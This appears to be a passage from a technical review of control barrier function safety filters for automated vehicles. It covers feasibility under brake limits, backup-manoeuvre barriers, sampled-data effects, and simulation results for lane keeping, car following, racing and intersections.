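The proofs for car following and lane keeping show that h never turns negative if the controls satisfy the condition at every moment, but they do not show that such controls exist. In the example with two cars in one lane, the rear car drives at 20 m/s, the front car at 15 m/s, and their centres are 14 m apart. With a safety radius of 5 m and both gains at 1 per second, the rear car's acceleration may be at most −2.1 m/s² plus the acceleration of the front car. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car must brake at 10.1 m/s² to satisfy the condition. Ordinary tyres on a dry road reach perhaps 8 to 10 m/s², and the calculations below use 8. The quadratic program then has no solution, although h and h1 are both positive and the proof covers this state.

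A filter problem is feasible if at least one command within the vehicle's limits solves it. Here no choice of gain would prevent the crash. If both cars brake at 8 m/s², the rear car needs 25 m to stop and the front car 14.1 m, so the distance between their centres would have to shrink to 3.1 m for both to stop. The cars touch at 4.5 m, when the rear car is still moving at almost 5 m/s.

Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026), in *On the Degree of Safety*, call this intrinsic infeasibility, meaning that the safe set contains states from which no permitted control can keep the system inside. In representational infeasibility, the set is sound, and the condition fails only because the chosen barrier or gain is too demanding. They recommend testing the set first. At every point on its boundary, some permitted control must stop the state from leaving. Adjusting the gain makes sense only if the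 set passes this test. A set defined by distance alone always fails, because it includes states in which the car has reached the safety radius and is still closing.

In the example, a point with limited acceleration moves in a corridor, with a second-order condition for each wall. When the program no longer had a solution, doubling the gain from 4 to 8 made it solvable again only briefly, and the point left the corridor. The point also left the corridor when it braked fully from the start.

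### A limit on the gain

Suppose the obstacle is stationary, and let g be the distance the car has left before it reaches the safety radius. With h = g, the derivatives are ḣ = −v and ḧ = −a. With equal gains k, the second-order condition requires the car to brake at a rate of at least

2kv − k²g = kv + k(v − kg)

The guaranteed set consists of the states with g ≥ 0 and h1 = kg − v ≥ 0. In this set the last bracket is never positive, so the filter never requires more than kv, and it requires exactly kv where v = kg. For maximum braking a_b and top speed v_max, the program is therefore feasible throughout the set only if

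k ≤ a_b / v_max

With maximum braking of 8 m/s² and a top speed of 30 m/s, k can be at most 0.267 per second. At top speed the car must then have g ≥ v/k = 112 m, twice the physical stopping distance of v²/(2a_b) = 56 m. The gap is this long because on the edge of the set the speed falls in proportion to the remaining distance, so the car brakes fully only at the first instant and then ever more gently. The same gain is even more cautious at lower speeds. At 15 m/s it requires 56 m, although the car can stop in 14 m. The squared-distance barrier with a 5 m radius allows about twice the gain but leads to nearly the same gap.

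The requirement g ≥ v/k is a time gap of 1/k, here 3.75 seconds, and other time-gap barriers run into the same limit. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (Molnar, Orosz and Ames, 2023) uses a gap of 1.67 seconds at speeds up to 15 m/s. At the edge of the safe set at 15 m/s, a car approaching a stationary vehicle must brake at 9 m/s² to stay in the set, and the paper's proof assumes unlimited acceleration. With barriers based on plain distance or time to conflict, the cruise controller also needs the acceleration of the car ahead, which it receives by radio.

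When the gains are unequal, the smaller one can define the guaranteed set and limit the braking, while the larger one determines how late the filter intervenes. The table shows this for a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s and holds that speed until the filter intervenes. The last row uses a barrier that subtracts the stopping distance.

| Design | Smallest gap in the guaranteed set at 30 m/s | Gap at which the filter starts to brake | Hardest braking on this approach | Hardest braking anywhere in the set |
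|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gains 0.267 | 112 m | 225 m | 2.9 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Gains 0.267 and 2 | 112 m | 128 m | 5.9 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Both gains 0.72 | 42 m | 83 m | 7.9 m/s² | 21.6 m/s² |
| Stopping distance, gain 2 | 56 m | 71 m | just under 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

With the gain of 0.72 in the third row, the guaranteed set includes gaps of 42 m, from which no car with these brakes can stop. Tuning the gain in a simulation of a car approaching from far away would miss this problem, because with equal gains the car never brakes harder than kv/e, or 0.37 kv.

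Xiao and Belta address the brake limit by multiplying the functions in the higher-order condition by a penalty p, which for linear functions amounts to tuning the gain. Their simulated car starts at 20 m/s, 100 m behind one doing 13.9 m/s, and has a target speed of 24 m/s. Its brakes are limited to 0.4 g, or 3.9 m/s². With p = 1 for linear functions and p = 0.02 for quadratic ones, the condition never conflicts with this limit, so they leave the limit out of the program. The formula kv/e explains the linear result, because the car closes at up to 10.1 m/s and so needs to brake at no more than 3.7 m/s². But if another vehicle cut in at the edge of the guaranteed set, the same gain would require 10.1 m/s². A smaller p would reduce the required braking, but it would also shrink the set in which the car has to start.

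Other methods change the gain while the car is driving. Lin and colleagues list adaptive, optimal-decay and rate-tunable barriers as ways to fix representational infeasibility. These can recover the states between 56 m and 112 m, where full braking still prevents a collision, but not those below 56 m.

### Subtracting the stopping distance

The barrier in the last row of the table is

h = g − v²/(2a_b)

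ḣ = −v (1 + a/a_b)

Full braking, a = −a_b, gives ḣ = 0, so at least one permitted command satisfies ḣ ≥ −k h wherever h is non-negative. This barrier is the lengthwise counterpart of the lane barrier that subtracts the lateral stopping distance. If the car ahead is moving and brakes no harder than a_b, the barrier subtracts the difference between the two stopping distances, (v² − v_L²)/(2a_b), when the rear car is faster. For the two cars 14 m apart, this gives 14 − 5 − 10.9 = −1.9 m, which correctly places the state that the second-order condition accepted outside the safe set.

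The two cars may also have different brakes. If the rear car brakes better, the cars can be closest while both are still moving. Ames and colleagues work out these cases in their 2016 paper for a time gap of 1.8 seconds, which the car must keep even while both vehicles brake as hard as they can. Their optimal barrier requires the distance to be at least the largest value, over the whole manoeuvre, of the distance lost so far plus 1.8 seconds of travel at the car's speed at that moment. A simpler, conservative barrier adds 1.8 seconds of travel at the initial speed to the largest distance lost. For a car at 25 m/s behind a stationary vehicle, keeping only the plain time gap of 45 m would require impossible braking. If both vehicles can brake at 8 m/s², the optimal barrier requires 52 m and the conservative one 84 m.

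In a simulation, a car started at 18 m/s, 150 m behind one doing 10 m/s, with acceleration and braking limited to 0.25 g. With the plain time-gap barrier, the car exceeded these limits. With either stopping-distance barrier, it stayed within them, started braking earlier and took longer to reach its desired speed.

These barriers depend on knowing how well both vehicles can brake. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 90 m to stop from 30 m/s, and a barrier built for 8 m/s² lets it get much too close to the vehicle ahead. A designer who assumes 5 m/s² everywhere gets long gaps on dry roads.

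Braking also has no effect on the distance to an obstacle directly to the side, and at low speed steering has little effect either. *SCET-CBF* (2026) uses a barrier with a braking margin for a bicycle model that moves among obstacles in any direction. It proves that the condition is feasible for one obstacle with constant velocity, provided that the vehicle moves at 0.2 m/s or faster and the braking parameter stays below 0.06 m/s². The parameter has to be this low because of slow sideways passes.

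### Softened constraints

A designer can make any filter feasible by letting the program violate the condition and penalising the violation. The constraint becomes A_a a + A_δ tan δ ≤ b + ε, where the program chooses the slack ε ≥ 0 and its objective includes a penalty on ε². The two-car example, with slack measured in m/s², shows how strongly the result depends on the penalty's weight. The driver wants to hold the speed, but the condition requires braking at 10.1 m/s². If the penalty on ε² has 100 times the weight of the change in acceleration, the filter brakes at the full 8 m/s². With equal weights, it brakes at only 5 m/s² and leaves more than a third of the braking force unused.

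A squared penalty also allows small violations when none is necessary. Suppose the car follows another at constant speed, the driver keeps asking for 1 m/s² of acceleration, the penalty weight is 100, and both gains are 0.267. The car settles 14 cm inside the safety radius. A penalty proportional to ε avoids this if its weight is large enough, because the controller then violates the constraint only when no permitted command can satisfy it.

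A hard constraint on the distance, as in the cruise controllers of Ames and colleagues, is the safer choice as long as the barrier accounts for the brake limits. Otherwise the computer has no command that satisfies the constraint when the danger is greatest, and the designer must specify a fallback. Full braking is the obvious fallback for a car ahead, but not for a lane edge.

### Barriers built from a backup manoeuvre

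Stopping distances have simple formulas only for simple motions. A backup barrier uses a simulation instead, as the lane barrier of Squires and colleagues does. The designer chooses a backup controller, such as full braking or a return to the middle of the lane, and a small set of states in which this controller can keep the car indefinitely, such as standing still. The filter simulates the backup controller from the current state over a fixed horizon. The barrier value is the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, provided the path ends in the small set.

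Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, show that the stopping-distance barrier is the special case of full braking. They also prove that the program is always feasible. Write φ_t(x) for the state that the car reaches if it starts at x and follows the backup for t seconds. For each clock time θ within the horizon, let H be the safety margin of the state predicted for that time:

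H(t) = h(φ_(θ−t)(x(t)))

The filter requires Ḣ ≥ −k H for every such θ. Suppose that the car actually follows the backup for a short time dt. It arrives at φ_dt(x), and the new prediction for the time θ is

φ_(θ−t−dt)(φ_dt(x)) = φ_(θ−t)(x)

The prediction does not change while the car follows the backup command that the prediction assumes, so Ḣ = 0. Since H is non-negative at every state in the barrier's safe set, the backup command satisfies the condition Ḣ ≥ −k H there for all values of θ at once.

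The end of the horizon needs a separate argument because it moves forward in time. As it does, the predicted end state moves along the backup path inside the small set, where the proof assumes that the backup satisfies the condition. If the car ends at a standstill, the end state does not move.

The backup command is designed to stay within the brake and steering limits, so the program always has at least one solution. Any solution keeps the car in the set where this argument applies, so the program remains solvable. This property is called recursive feasibility. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) starts from the same argument and derives a closed-form filter.

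For example, a car at position s and speed v that brakes fully, with deceleration a_b, will stop at s + v²/(2a_b). This stopping point does not move during full braking, but it moves forward as soon as the driver brakes less. The present acceleration affects the predicted positions immediately, so the barrier needs only one derivative and one gain. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds quite generally, except at isolated states.

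The filter must simulate the backup manoeuvre at every update and check the condition at many points along the path, which takes computing time. The safe set also depends on the chosen manoeuvre. For a car model with three states, Chen and colleagues needed 1.4 ms for the simulation and 3.6 ms to solve the program. A barrier computed in advance needed only 0.5 ms, after 37 seconds of preparation, but computing one in advance becomes impractical beyond four or five states. The backup barrier also ran on a quadrotor model with 16 states, in about 33 ms.

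In their lane-keeping test, a gentle backup controller that returned the car to the lane centre gave a safe set visibly smaller than the largest possible one. A more aggressive controller that also stopped the car gave a set almost identical to the largest. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the safe set systematically. It computes a region from which a controller can reach the original backup set within the limits, then uses that region and controller as the new backup.

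The forecast must also cover what other road users will do. Chen and colleagues note that the method handles malicious disturbances poorly, and in their aeroplane example they assume that the other plane holds its heading. When a human is driving, the driver's steering is uncertain too. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) designs a filter for an 8,850 kg vehicle braking on a road that is slippery on one side, and assumes that the driver holds the current steering angle over the whole horizon.

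The barrier in *Future-Focused Control Barrier Functions for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Black, Jankovic and colleagues, 2022) is the smallest future distance between two vehicles if both keep their present velocity. This distance has an explicit formula, so no simulation is needed. For a car directly behind another, the barrier amounts to a minimum time to conflict. It does not guarantee feasibility, because constant velocity is a forecast and not a rescue manoeuvre. A joint controller of all vehicles is guaranteed to avoid collisions only while its program has a solution. A relaxed version, which tolerates predicted conflicts while the vehicles are still far apart, was feasible more often in simulated intersections.

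### Switching to the backup instead

Two related methods use the same simulation but no barrier condition. At each update, model predictive shielding applies the nominal command only if the car could follow the nominal controller until the next update and then still complete the backup. Otherwise, the car executes the backup. The gatekeeper method tries many switching times and lets the nominal controller continue if the backup would succeed after any of them. If a car cannot change lanes safely now but could in three seconds, once a neighbour has passed, shielding would start the backup, while gatekeeper would let the nominal controller continue.

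Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, prove that gatekeeper accepts the nominal command in every state where shielding does. It also accepts the command wherever the backup barrier leaves it unchanged, except on the edge of that region. They compare the methods in two simulations with five runs each. In the first, a robot must pass through a hallway with an obstacle that moves faster than it does, and it can retreat into a side pocket. In the second, a car with a detailed tyre model drives at 10 m/s on a five-lane road. Its own lane is clear, the next lane contains a moving vehicle, and the backup is to change to an empty lane beyond that vehicle.

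| Method | Hallway: nominal command kept | Hallway: goal reached | Road: nominal command kept | Road: computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier | 28.8% | no | 60.8% | 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% | 2.6 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% | 3.6 ms |

On the road, the backup barrier and shielding both made the car change lanes unnecessarily. This was largely because the chosen backup required the car to cross an occupied lane to reach safety. The barrier would probably have intervened far less if the backup had been to brake in the car's own clear lane.

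Gatekeeper also has to predict the nominal controller. It simulated that controller for up to ten seconds in the hallway and six on the road, which is possible when the controller is a planning program but not when it is a human driver. A backup barrier has to predict only the backup manoeuvre, and it can correct a command slightly, whereas the other two methods either accept the command or replace it with the entire backup manoeuvre.

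### Several constraints and one set of tyres

A filter for real traffic enforces many conditions together. Return to the two cars 14 m apart, with the front car at a steady 15 m/s, but now 1 m to the left of the example car's centre line. The distance condition is 28a + 2d̈ ≤ −58, where d̈ is the sideways acceleration, so the car can brake, steer right or do both. Two more conditions apply:

- A tailgater follows directly behind at 20 m/s, with its centre 7 m back. With the same radius and gains, its barrier forbids braking harder than 1.7 m/s².
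- The car is in the middle of its lane, and the right-hand line, with gains of 2, forbids accelerating to the right at more than 3.4 m/s².

Any two of the three conditions have a common solution. Without the lane line, the car could brake at 1.7 m/s² and swerve at 5 m/s². Without the tailgater, it could brake harder. With all three, it must brake at 1.8 m/s² or more but no more than 1.7 m/s², so the program has no solution. This happens even though the car starts inside each barrier's own guaranteed set.

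*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) points out that testing several quadratic barriers one at a time does not establish that they are jointly feasible. It also proves that for a single quadratic barrier with unlimited controls, the condition is feasible either for every positive gain or for none, so increasing the gain cannot make an infeasible condition feasible.

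Softening helps only if the penalties reflect a sensible order of priority. The rear constraint should be relaxed first, since the tailgater can brake too and the example car cannot get out of its way. A backup barrier instead avoids the conflict. If one manoeuvre keeps all the margins non-negative, it satisfies all the conditions, because its forecasts do not change while the car follows it. If braking would bring the tailgater too close and no other manoeuvre is available, the state is outside the safe set from the start.

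Brakes and steering also share the same tyres. To a good approximation, the grip of the road limits the combined acceleration:

√(a² + a_y²) ≤ a_grip

where a_y is the sideways acceleration relative to the ground, including what the car needs to follow a bend. Separate limits of 8 m/s² for braking and for steering would allow a combined 11.3 m/s². A quadratic program accepts only linear constraints, so a designer can replace the circle with a polygon inside it. An octagon gives away at most 8 per cent of the grip.

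Cornering uses part of the tyres' grip, which leaves less for braking. At 30 m/s on a bend of 200 m radius, it takes up 4.5 m/s². With 8 m/s² of grip, the bend lengthens the stopping distance only from 56 m to 60 m, because cornering uses less grip as the car slows. On a wet road with 5 m/s² of grip, only 2.2 m/s² remains for braking at first, and the stopping distance grows from 90 m to 112 m. A stopping-distance barrier that ignores the bend would underestimate this distance by 22 m. Because the permitted braking depends on speed, the limit involves both the state and the controls. *Enforcing Mixed State-Input Constraints with Multiple Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the backup method to limits of this type, although in practice the filter checks them only at discrete points along the predicted path.

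### Between two updates

The proofs assume that the controls satisfy the condition at every instant, but a computer holds each command until the next update. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) points out that meeting the condition only at the updates does not guarantee safety. If h falls throughout an interval T at the constant rate k h, with h measured at the start, it loses a fraction kT of its value, so a gain k above 1/T can make h negative in one step. With ten updates a second, that threshold is 10 per second, although the continuous-time proof accepts any positive gain.

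The late reaction has a larger effect. If the car ahead starts to brake fully just after an update, the example car holds its speed for up to one more interval. At 20 m/s and the 0.1-second interval that Xiao and Belta use, this adds up to 2 m to its stopping distance. A stopping-distance barrier therefore needs an extra margin of vT, and a delay in the brakes increases that margin in the same way.

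One remedy is to add a margin that grows with the interval between updates. The 2021 paper tightens the condition by a bound on the error that can build up in that interval, and notes that a larger margin demands more control. The margin can therefore make the program infeasible. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) uses no derivatives. It predicts the state at the next update and limits how far h may fall by then, with a margin proportional to T that covers the time in between. The relative degree no longer matters, but the condition is generally not linear in the controls, so an ordinary quadratic program may be unable to handle it. A designer can also leave out the margin and accept small violations. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that the state then stays in a slightly enlarged set if the updates are frequent enough.

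For backup barriers, holding the command between updates undermines the key step of the proof, because the car no longer follows the forecast exactly. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) restores the argument by simulating a backup that also holds its commands between updates. This correction matters for a backup that steers back to the lane centre, because its command changes continuously, but full braking hardly needs it, because the command stays the same until the car stops.

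## Simulations with one filtered car

The proofs apply to a car that moves exactly as its model predicts, and most of them assume that the quadratic program always has a solution. Simulations can test both assumptions before road tests and measure how long the filter takes to compute. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the simulated car differs from the filter's model and on how the other vehicles behave.

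### Lane keeping and cruise control together, 2016

A car that follows another while keeping its lane needs both barriers to hold at once, and the two tasks affect each other. Forward speed changes how the car responds to steering, and turning while sliding sideways changes the forward acceleration. In *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016) proved the combination safe and then ran it in CarSim, a standard vehicle simulator in the car industry. Their simulated car is more detailed than those in the newer studies below.

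The lane-keeping model has four states (offset, sideways velocity, heading and turning rate) and tyre forces proportional to slip. The barrier h must be negative wherever a state exceeds its limit, such as 0.9 m for the offset. Inside the limits, some steering angle of at most 3.4 degrees must satisfy ḣ ≥ −k h. This must hold for every speed from 15 to 30 m/s and every road that turns at up to 0.1 radians per second, which at 22 m/s is a bend radius of 220 m or more.

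Nobody can check infinitely many states one by one, so Xu and colleagues used sum-of-squares optimisation. A sum of squares such as x² + (x − 3y)² can never be negative, and a computer can search for polynomials of this form by convex optimisation, which finds the best solution reliably. To make h negative wherever the offset d exceeds 0.9 m, for example, the program looks for a second polynomial p, itself a sum of squares, such that

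−h − (d² − 0.81) p − ε

is also a sum of squares for a small positive ε. Where |d| is 0.9 m or more, the term (d² − 0.81) p is at least zero, so −h must be positive. The other limits and the barrier condition take the same form.

The barrier condition multiplies the unknown barrier by an unknown steering law, and convex optimisation cannot handle a product of two unknowns. The method therefore alternates between fixing the barrier to find a better steering law and fixing the steering law to enlarge the safe set, which never shrinks from one round to the next. The filter uses the final barrier but not the steering law.

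For car following, the same technique gave unnecessarily long distances. Xu and colleagues used the stopping-distance barrier of Ames and colleagues instead.

The joint proof uses a contract between the two functions. Lane keeping assumes a speed between 15 and 30 m/s and guarantees that the sideways velocity stays below 1 m/s and the turning rate below 0.3 radians per second. Cruise control assumes these two limits and guarantees the speed range. The argument is not circular because both guarantees hold at the start and neither can fail first, since each function's assumption is true as long as the other's guarantee holds. The coupling has little effect on cruise control, because the product of the two limits is 0.3 m/s², compared with a braking limit of 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²). Each function can then solve its own small quadratic program, and both programs have closed-form solutions.

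The speed range limits the proof to flowing traffic. If the car ahead slowed to 10 m/s, the follower would have to slow below the range, and the assumption behind the lane-keeping barrier would no longer hold.

The CarSim model has 16 degrees of freedom, while the proof uses a linear tyre model and a point mass. In the one published run, a 1,650 kg car started at 18 m/s, 65 m behind a car travelling at 17 m/s, on a road whose curvature changed abruptly three times. Both barriers stayed positive, the time gap never fell below 1.8 seconds, and braking and steering stayed within their limits. This is evidence that the barriers tolerate some error in the model, but the run was too gentle to show much about hard manoeuvres, in which tyre forces are no longer proportional to slip. Xu and colleagues give no computing time but expect the closed-form filter to need no more computation than a classic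 feedback controller.

### Road edges of any shape

A lane line has a fixed value of d, but d varies along the edge of a real road, which widens at merges and bends around islands. Maps usually store the edge as a polyline, a chain of straight segments. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* measures the distance to the polyline directly, without first replacing it with a simpler shape.

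The rate of change ḣ of the ordinary distance to a polyline can jump at corners, but the proof needs ḣ to be continuous. Suppose the left-hand edge turns 10 degrees to the right at one point, and a car passes on the inside at 20 m/s, heading midway between the edge's two directions. The car moves away from the edge at 1.7 m/s just before the corner and approaches it at 1.7 m/s just after, so ḣ drops instantly by 3.5 m/s.

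The filter instead uses a pseudo-distance from a 2014 trajectory planner. Each corner has a tangent direction, for instance the direction from the previous corner to the next one, and along a segment the tangent blends gradually from one end's direction to the other's. The pseudo-distance is the length of the line from the car to the point on the segment where that line is perpendicular to the blended tangent. Neighbouring segments share the tangent at their common corner, so the direction of measurement turns smoothly as the car passes.

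The paper's conclusion that the gradient of the pseudo-distance is also continuous does not follow, because the pseudo-distance is zero along the polyline, and a function with a continuous, non-zero gradient cannot be zero along a line with a sharp corner. In the example, with segments 10 m long and the car 3.5 m from the edge, ḣ still drops by 3.7 m/s. A filter could use the smooth measuring direction in place of the true gradient, but this would introduce an error of up to half the corner's angle. In practice, closely spaced points solve most of the problem. If each corner turns the edge by only one degree, the drop is about 0.35 m/s.

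The filter uses the single-gain barrier condition, which estimates the next value of h from a Taylor series and includes a margin for the omitted terms. The condition comes from *High Order Control Barrier Functions*, a 2025 paper by two of the same researchers that has nearly the same title as Xiao and Belta's journal article. The 2025 paper proves that h cannot become negative at any update if the margin is at least Γ Δt³/6, where Δt is the time between updates and Γ is an upper bound on the magnitude of the third derivative of h.

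In the simulations, however, the researchers set the margin to zero. *TTCBF* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) restores it. The paper's revised condition looks two updates ahead, because in its discrete-time model a command needs two updates to affect a barrier of relative degree two. The condition also estimates the worst remainder from the limits on the controls. In the road-edge simulation, which allows accelerations of ±40 m/s² and 20 updates a second, the formula gives a margin of 13 cm for an edge straight ahead, which is large for a simulated car 16 cm long. For a full-size car limited to ±8 m/s², the margin would be about 3 cm, which is easily tolerable. Looking further ahead also changes the effect of the single gain. If α(h) = 0.1 h and the margin is ignored, the equivalent pair of gains falls from 2.1 and 38 per second to 1.1 and 19, so the filter intervenes earlier.

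The road-edge study used four maps: a laboratory road network with highway merges, a German highway interchange, an urban intersection and an artificial intersection with curved lanes. The researchers used a deliberately undertrained driving policy so that the filter would have to intervene often enough. The policy drove five 30-second runs on each map, with and without the filter. The filter represents the car's shape with three discs and its motion with the kinematic bicycle model.

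| Map | Collisions per run without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory network | 28.6 | 0 |
| Highway interchange | 26.2 | 0 |
| Urban intersection | 11.0 | 0 |
| Artificial intersection | 7.0 | 0 |

The filter thus prevented every collision in ten minutes of simulated driving on a road with no other vehicles. This is stronger evidence about the geometry than about the car, because the simulated controls were unrealistically strong. An acceleration of 40 m/s² is about four times what ordinary tyres can provide, and the permitted steering rate of 40 radians per second would turn the wheels by more than 110 degrees between two updates. With such controls the program almost always has a solution, so the simulation does not test the hardest problem for barrier filters. The paper notes that an abrupt narrowing of the road can leave the program without a solution, especially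 when the controls are tightly limited.

With three discs, each step took less than 25 ms on a laptop processor, fast enough for 40 updates a second. The time increases roughly in proportion to the number of discs, because each disc adds two inequalities and two distance calculations. Much of the time is probably due to the general-purpose Python software. *LACART* (Lopes, Shivam and Paiva, 2026) simulates a race-track filter that handles circular obstacles and track edges in one quadratic program. It reports a median of 0.31 ms per step, of which solving the quadratic program takes 0.023 ms.

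### Learning the distance between two rectangles

Representing cars with discs keeps the barrier function smooth but wastes space beside each car. *Learning-Based Control Barrier Function with Provably Safe Guarantees* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2024), presented at the European Control Conference in 2025, instead uses the distance between rectangles representing the cars.

Two rectangles are apart if their projections onto the lengthwise or crosswise axis of one of them do not overlap. For each rectangle, the algorithm measures the gap or overlap along both axes, then combines the results into one number. This number is positive when the cars are apart and negative when they overlap. When it is negative, its size indicates how far one car would have to move to separate them. For parallel cars, the positive value is the exact distance. At other angles it may underestimate the distance but never overestimates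 it, so any error is conservative.

The algorithm takes minima and maxima, which have kinks, so it is unsuitable as a barrier. Xu and Alrifaee therefore trained a small neural network with smooth functions to imitate it. The network takes the relative position and heading of the other car and returns the distance. They trained it on about 70,000 examples, and its largest error on 100,000 random test cases was 1.28 cm, or 16 per cent of the simulated car's width. The barrier is the network's output minus this error, and it has relative degree two for the bicycle model.

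The proof requires that the error never exceed 1.28 cm, which a random test makes likely but does not prove. Xu and Alrifaee also mention that they do not know the error in the network's derivatives. This matters less than it seems because the barrier is the network's output, not the true distance. The filter therefore needs the network's own derivatives, which it can calculate exactly.

They compared the learned barrier with one disc around each car in two simulated scenes. In the first, a car travelling at 1 m/s tried to overtake one travelling at 0.5 m/s, which changed lanes three times to block it and then stayed in its lane. The faster car got past with the learned barrier but not with the discs, even after the blocking had stopped.

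In the second scene, two cars, both with the filter, met head-on on a narrow road. The table shows how far each car moved aside as a percentage of its width, averaged over the two cars. If the cars are parallel as they pass, the smallest possible value can be calculated from their shapes alone.

| Barrier | Smallest possible evasion | Evasion in the simulation | Time to pass | Solving time per step |
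|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disc per car | 112% | 122% | 3.6 s | 11.3 ms |
| Learned rectangle distance | 58% | 83% | 3.0 s | 11.6 ms |

The learned distance reduced the evasion by about a third. Xu and Alrifaee report a reduction of 33.5 per cent, but their figures give 32. They tuned the gain and the target path separately for each barrier, so the comparison is between two well-adjusted designs. It covers only these two scenes and one kind of car.

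The simulated car is only twice as long as it is wide, so the learned distance would have a larger advantage for a full-size car. If the error were again 16 per cent of the width, two example cars could pass with 2.09 m between their centres, compared with 4.85 m with one disc per car. Three discs per car would reduce the 4.85 m to 2.34 m but need nine inequalities per pair of cars, whereas the learned distance needs one.

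### Overtaking on a race track

*Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control* puts a barrier in road coordinates under more pressure. The simulated car has the dimensions and limits of the Dallara AV-21, a full-size driverless race car, and overtakes slower opponents on four real circuits. The barrier is an ellipse around each opponent:

h = (Δs/A)² + (Δd/B)² − 1

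The half-width B is fixed, and the half-length A grows with the closing speed. The paper calls this growth a braking distance, but its formula divides the closing speed by twice the braking deceleration, which gives a time. The closing speed should probably be squared. At a closing speed of 10 m/s and a braking deceleration of 8 m/s², the printed formula gives 0.625 s and the squared one gives 6.25 m, so the difference matters to anyone who copies the design.

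The barrier is a constraint in a model predictive controller, which plans a short stretch of driving at every update and carries out only the first step. At each planned step, h may lose at most a given fraction of its value. A small fraction keeps the car well away from its opponents, and a large one lets it approach quickly. The study compares six fixed fractions with a learned policy that chooses the fraction at every step. It ran each setting 25 times per circuit, with opponents at five different speeds. A run succeeds if the car lasts 200 seconds without colliding or leaving the track.

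| Largest loss of h per step | Indianapolis | Kentucky | Laguna Seca | Monza | All 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 15% | 44% | 40% | 68% | 60% | 53% |
| 30% | 56% | 44% | 64% | 68% | 58% |
| 50% | 44% | 56% | 48% | 84% | 58% |
| 70% | 68% | 24% | 56% | 80% | 57% |
| 95% | 16% | 16% | 12% | 0% | 11% |
| Chosen by the learned policy | 72% | 48% | 76% | 72% | 67% |

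The strictest barrier did as badly as the loosest, although in theory it should be the safest. The controller treats the barrier, the track edges and the limit on sideways acceleration as soft constraints, so if a strict barrier requires more than the car can do, the controller has to violate at least one of them. The run ends if the car collides or leaves the track. This probably explains the poor result, although the paper does not test it. The learned policy had the best overall rate, but its lead of nine runs in a hundred over the best fixed settings could be chance.

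Even the best setting failed in a third of the runs. The simulator and the controller both use a kinematic bicycle model, so errors in the car model are unlikely to be the cause. More likely causes are the soft constraints and the assumption that opponents keep a constant speed, both of which the paper lists as limitations. The kinematic model also cannot represent sliding, although race cars corner close to the limit of their tyres, so the simulation cannot show how well the barrier works once the car begins to skid.

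Barriers that treat left and right alike do not choose a side, so the full system solves a separate mixed-integer program to decide on which side to pass. In a second experiment without this program, the success rate at Laguna Seca fell from 60 to 10 per cent with a fixed fraction of 50 per cent, and from 50 to 20 per cent with the learned policy. The same two settings had success rates of 48 and 76 per cent on this circuit in the main comparison, so the absolute rates vary between experiments, but the drop is large in both cases.

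On a laptop processor, each update took 1.6 ms for the controller, 5.5 ms for the choice of side and 0.8 ms for the learned policy. The total of 7.9 ms is well within the 20 ms between updates.

### Crossing traffic at an intersection

At an intersection, a car can often avoid a conflict by changing its speed alone. Suppose the example car is 40 m from the point where two roads cross and travels at 15 m/s, while a car on the other road is 45 m from that point and travels at 18 m/s. If both hold their speed, their centres come within 1.9 m of each other and the cars collide. If the example car brakes at 1.2 m/s², it passes behind the other car with at least 5.2 m between their centres.

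*Rural Intersection Safety for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles* describes barriers designed for this task by a University of Minnesota project led by Rajesh Rajamani. A quadratic program changes the car's nominal acceleration to keep a minimum distance from cross traffic. The researchers formulated a reactive and a predictive version and simulated them in MATLAB and in the Carla driving simulator, with measurement noise and uncertainty about what the cross traffic would do. The filter receives the other cars' movements by radio from equipment at the intersection, so it does not depend on seeing them.

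The University of Minnesota's *Safety feature for AVs shows promise for avoiding intersection crashes* (February 2026) reports that the barriers were effective in guaranteeing safety even at complex intersections. Neither account gives the number of runs, a collision rate or a computing time, so the claim is hard to compare with the failures in the racing study. The team also drove an automated minivan through a real intersection with a stop sign, where a radar unit reported cross traffic. The barrier controller was not on board, so the drive tested only the radar and the radio link.

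Simulators can also hide computation delays. In Carla's synchronous mode, the simulation pauses until the controller finishes computing. *Stochastic MPC with Multi-modal Predictions for Traffic Intersections* (2021), which plans intersection crossings without barrier functions, uses this mode and notes that its results exclude the delay. On a real road, a car at 25 m/s travels about 0.6 m during the 25 ms that the road-edge filter may need.

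The other car in that study follows a preset path whatever the controlled car does, so the study does not test how a filter handles a human driver, who might respond. If the driver on the crossing road also brakes at 1.2 m/s², out of caution or politeness, the gap that the example car had opened closes again, and the two cars' centres come within 2.6 m of each other, which is a collision. A filter would respond by braking harder, but whether it still has room to do so depends on when the other driver reacts.

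## Simulations with learned driving policies

The road-edge simulations relied on the mistakes of an undertrained policy, but fully trained policies also make mistakes, because of the way they learn. In reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that turns a car's observations into commands. A training algorithm lets the policy drive in a simulator, assigns a number called the reward to each step, and adjusts the network to increase the total reward. Collisions and slow driving both lower the total, so a trained policy can drive faster at the risk of more collisions.

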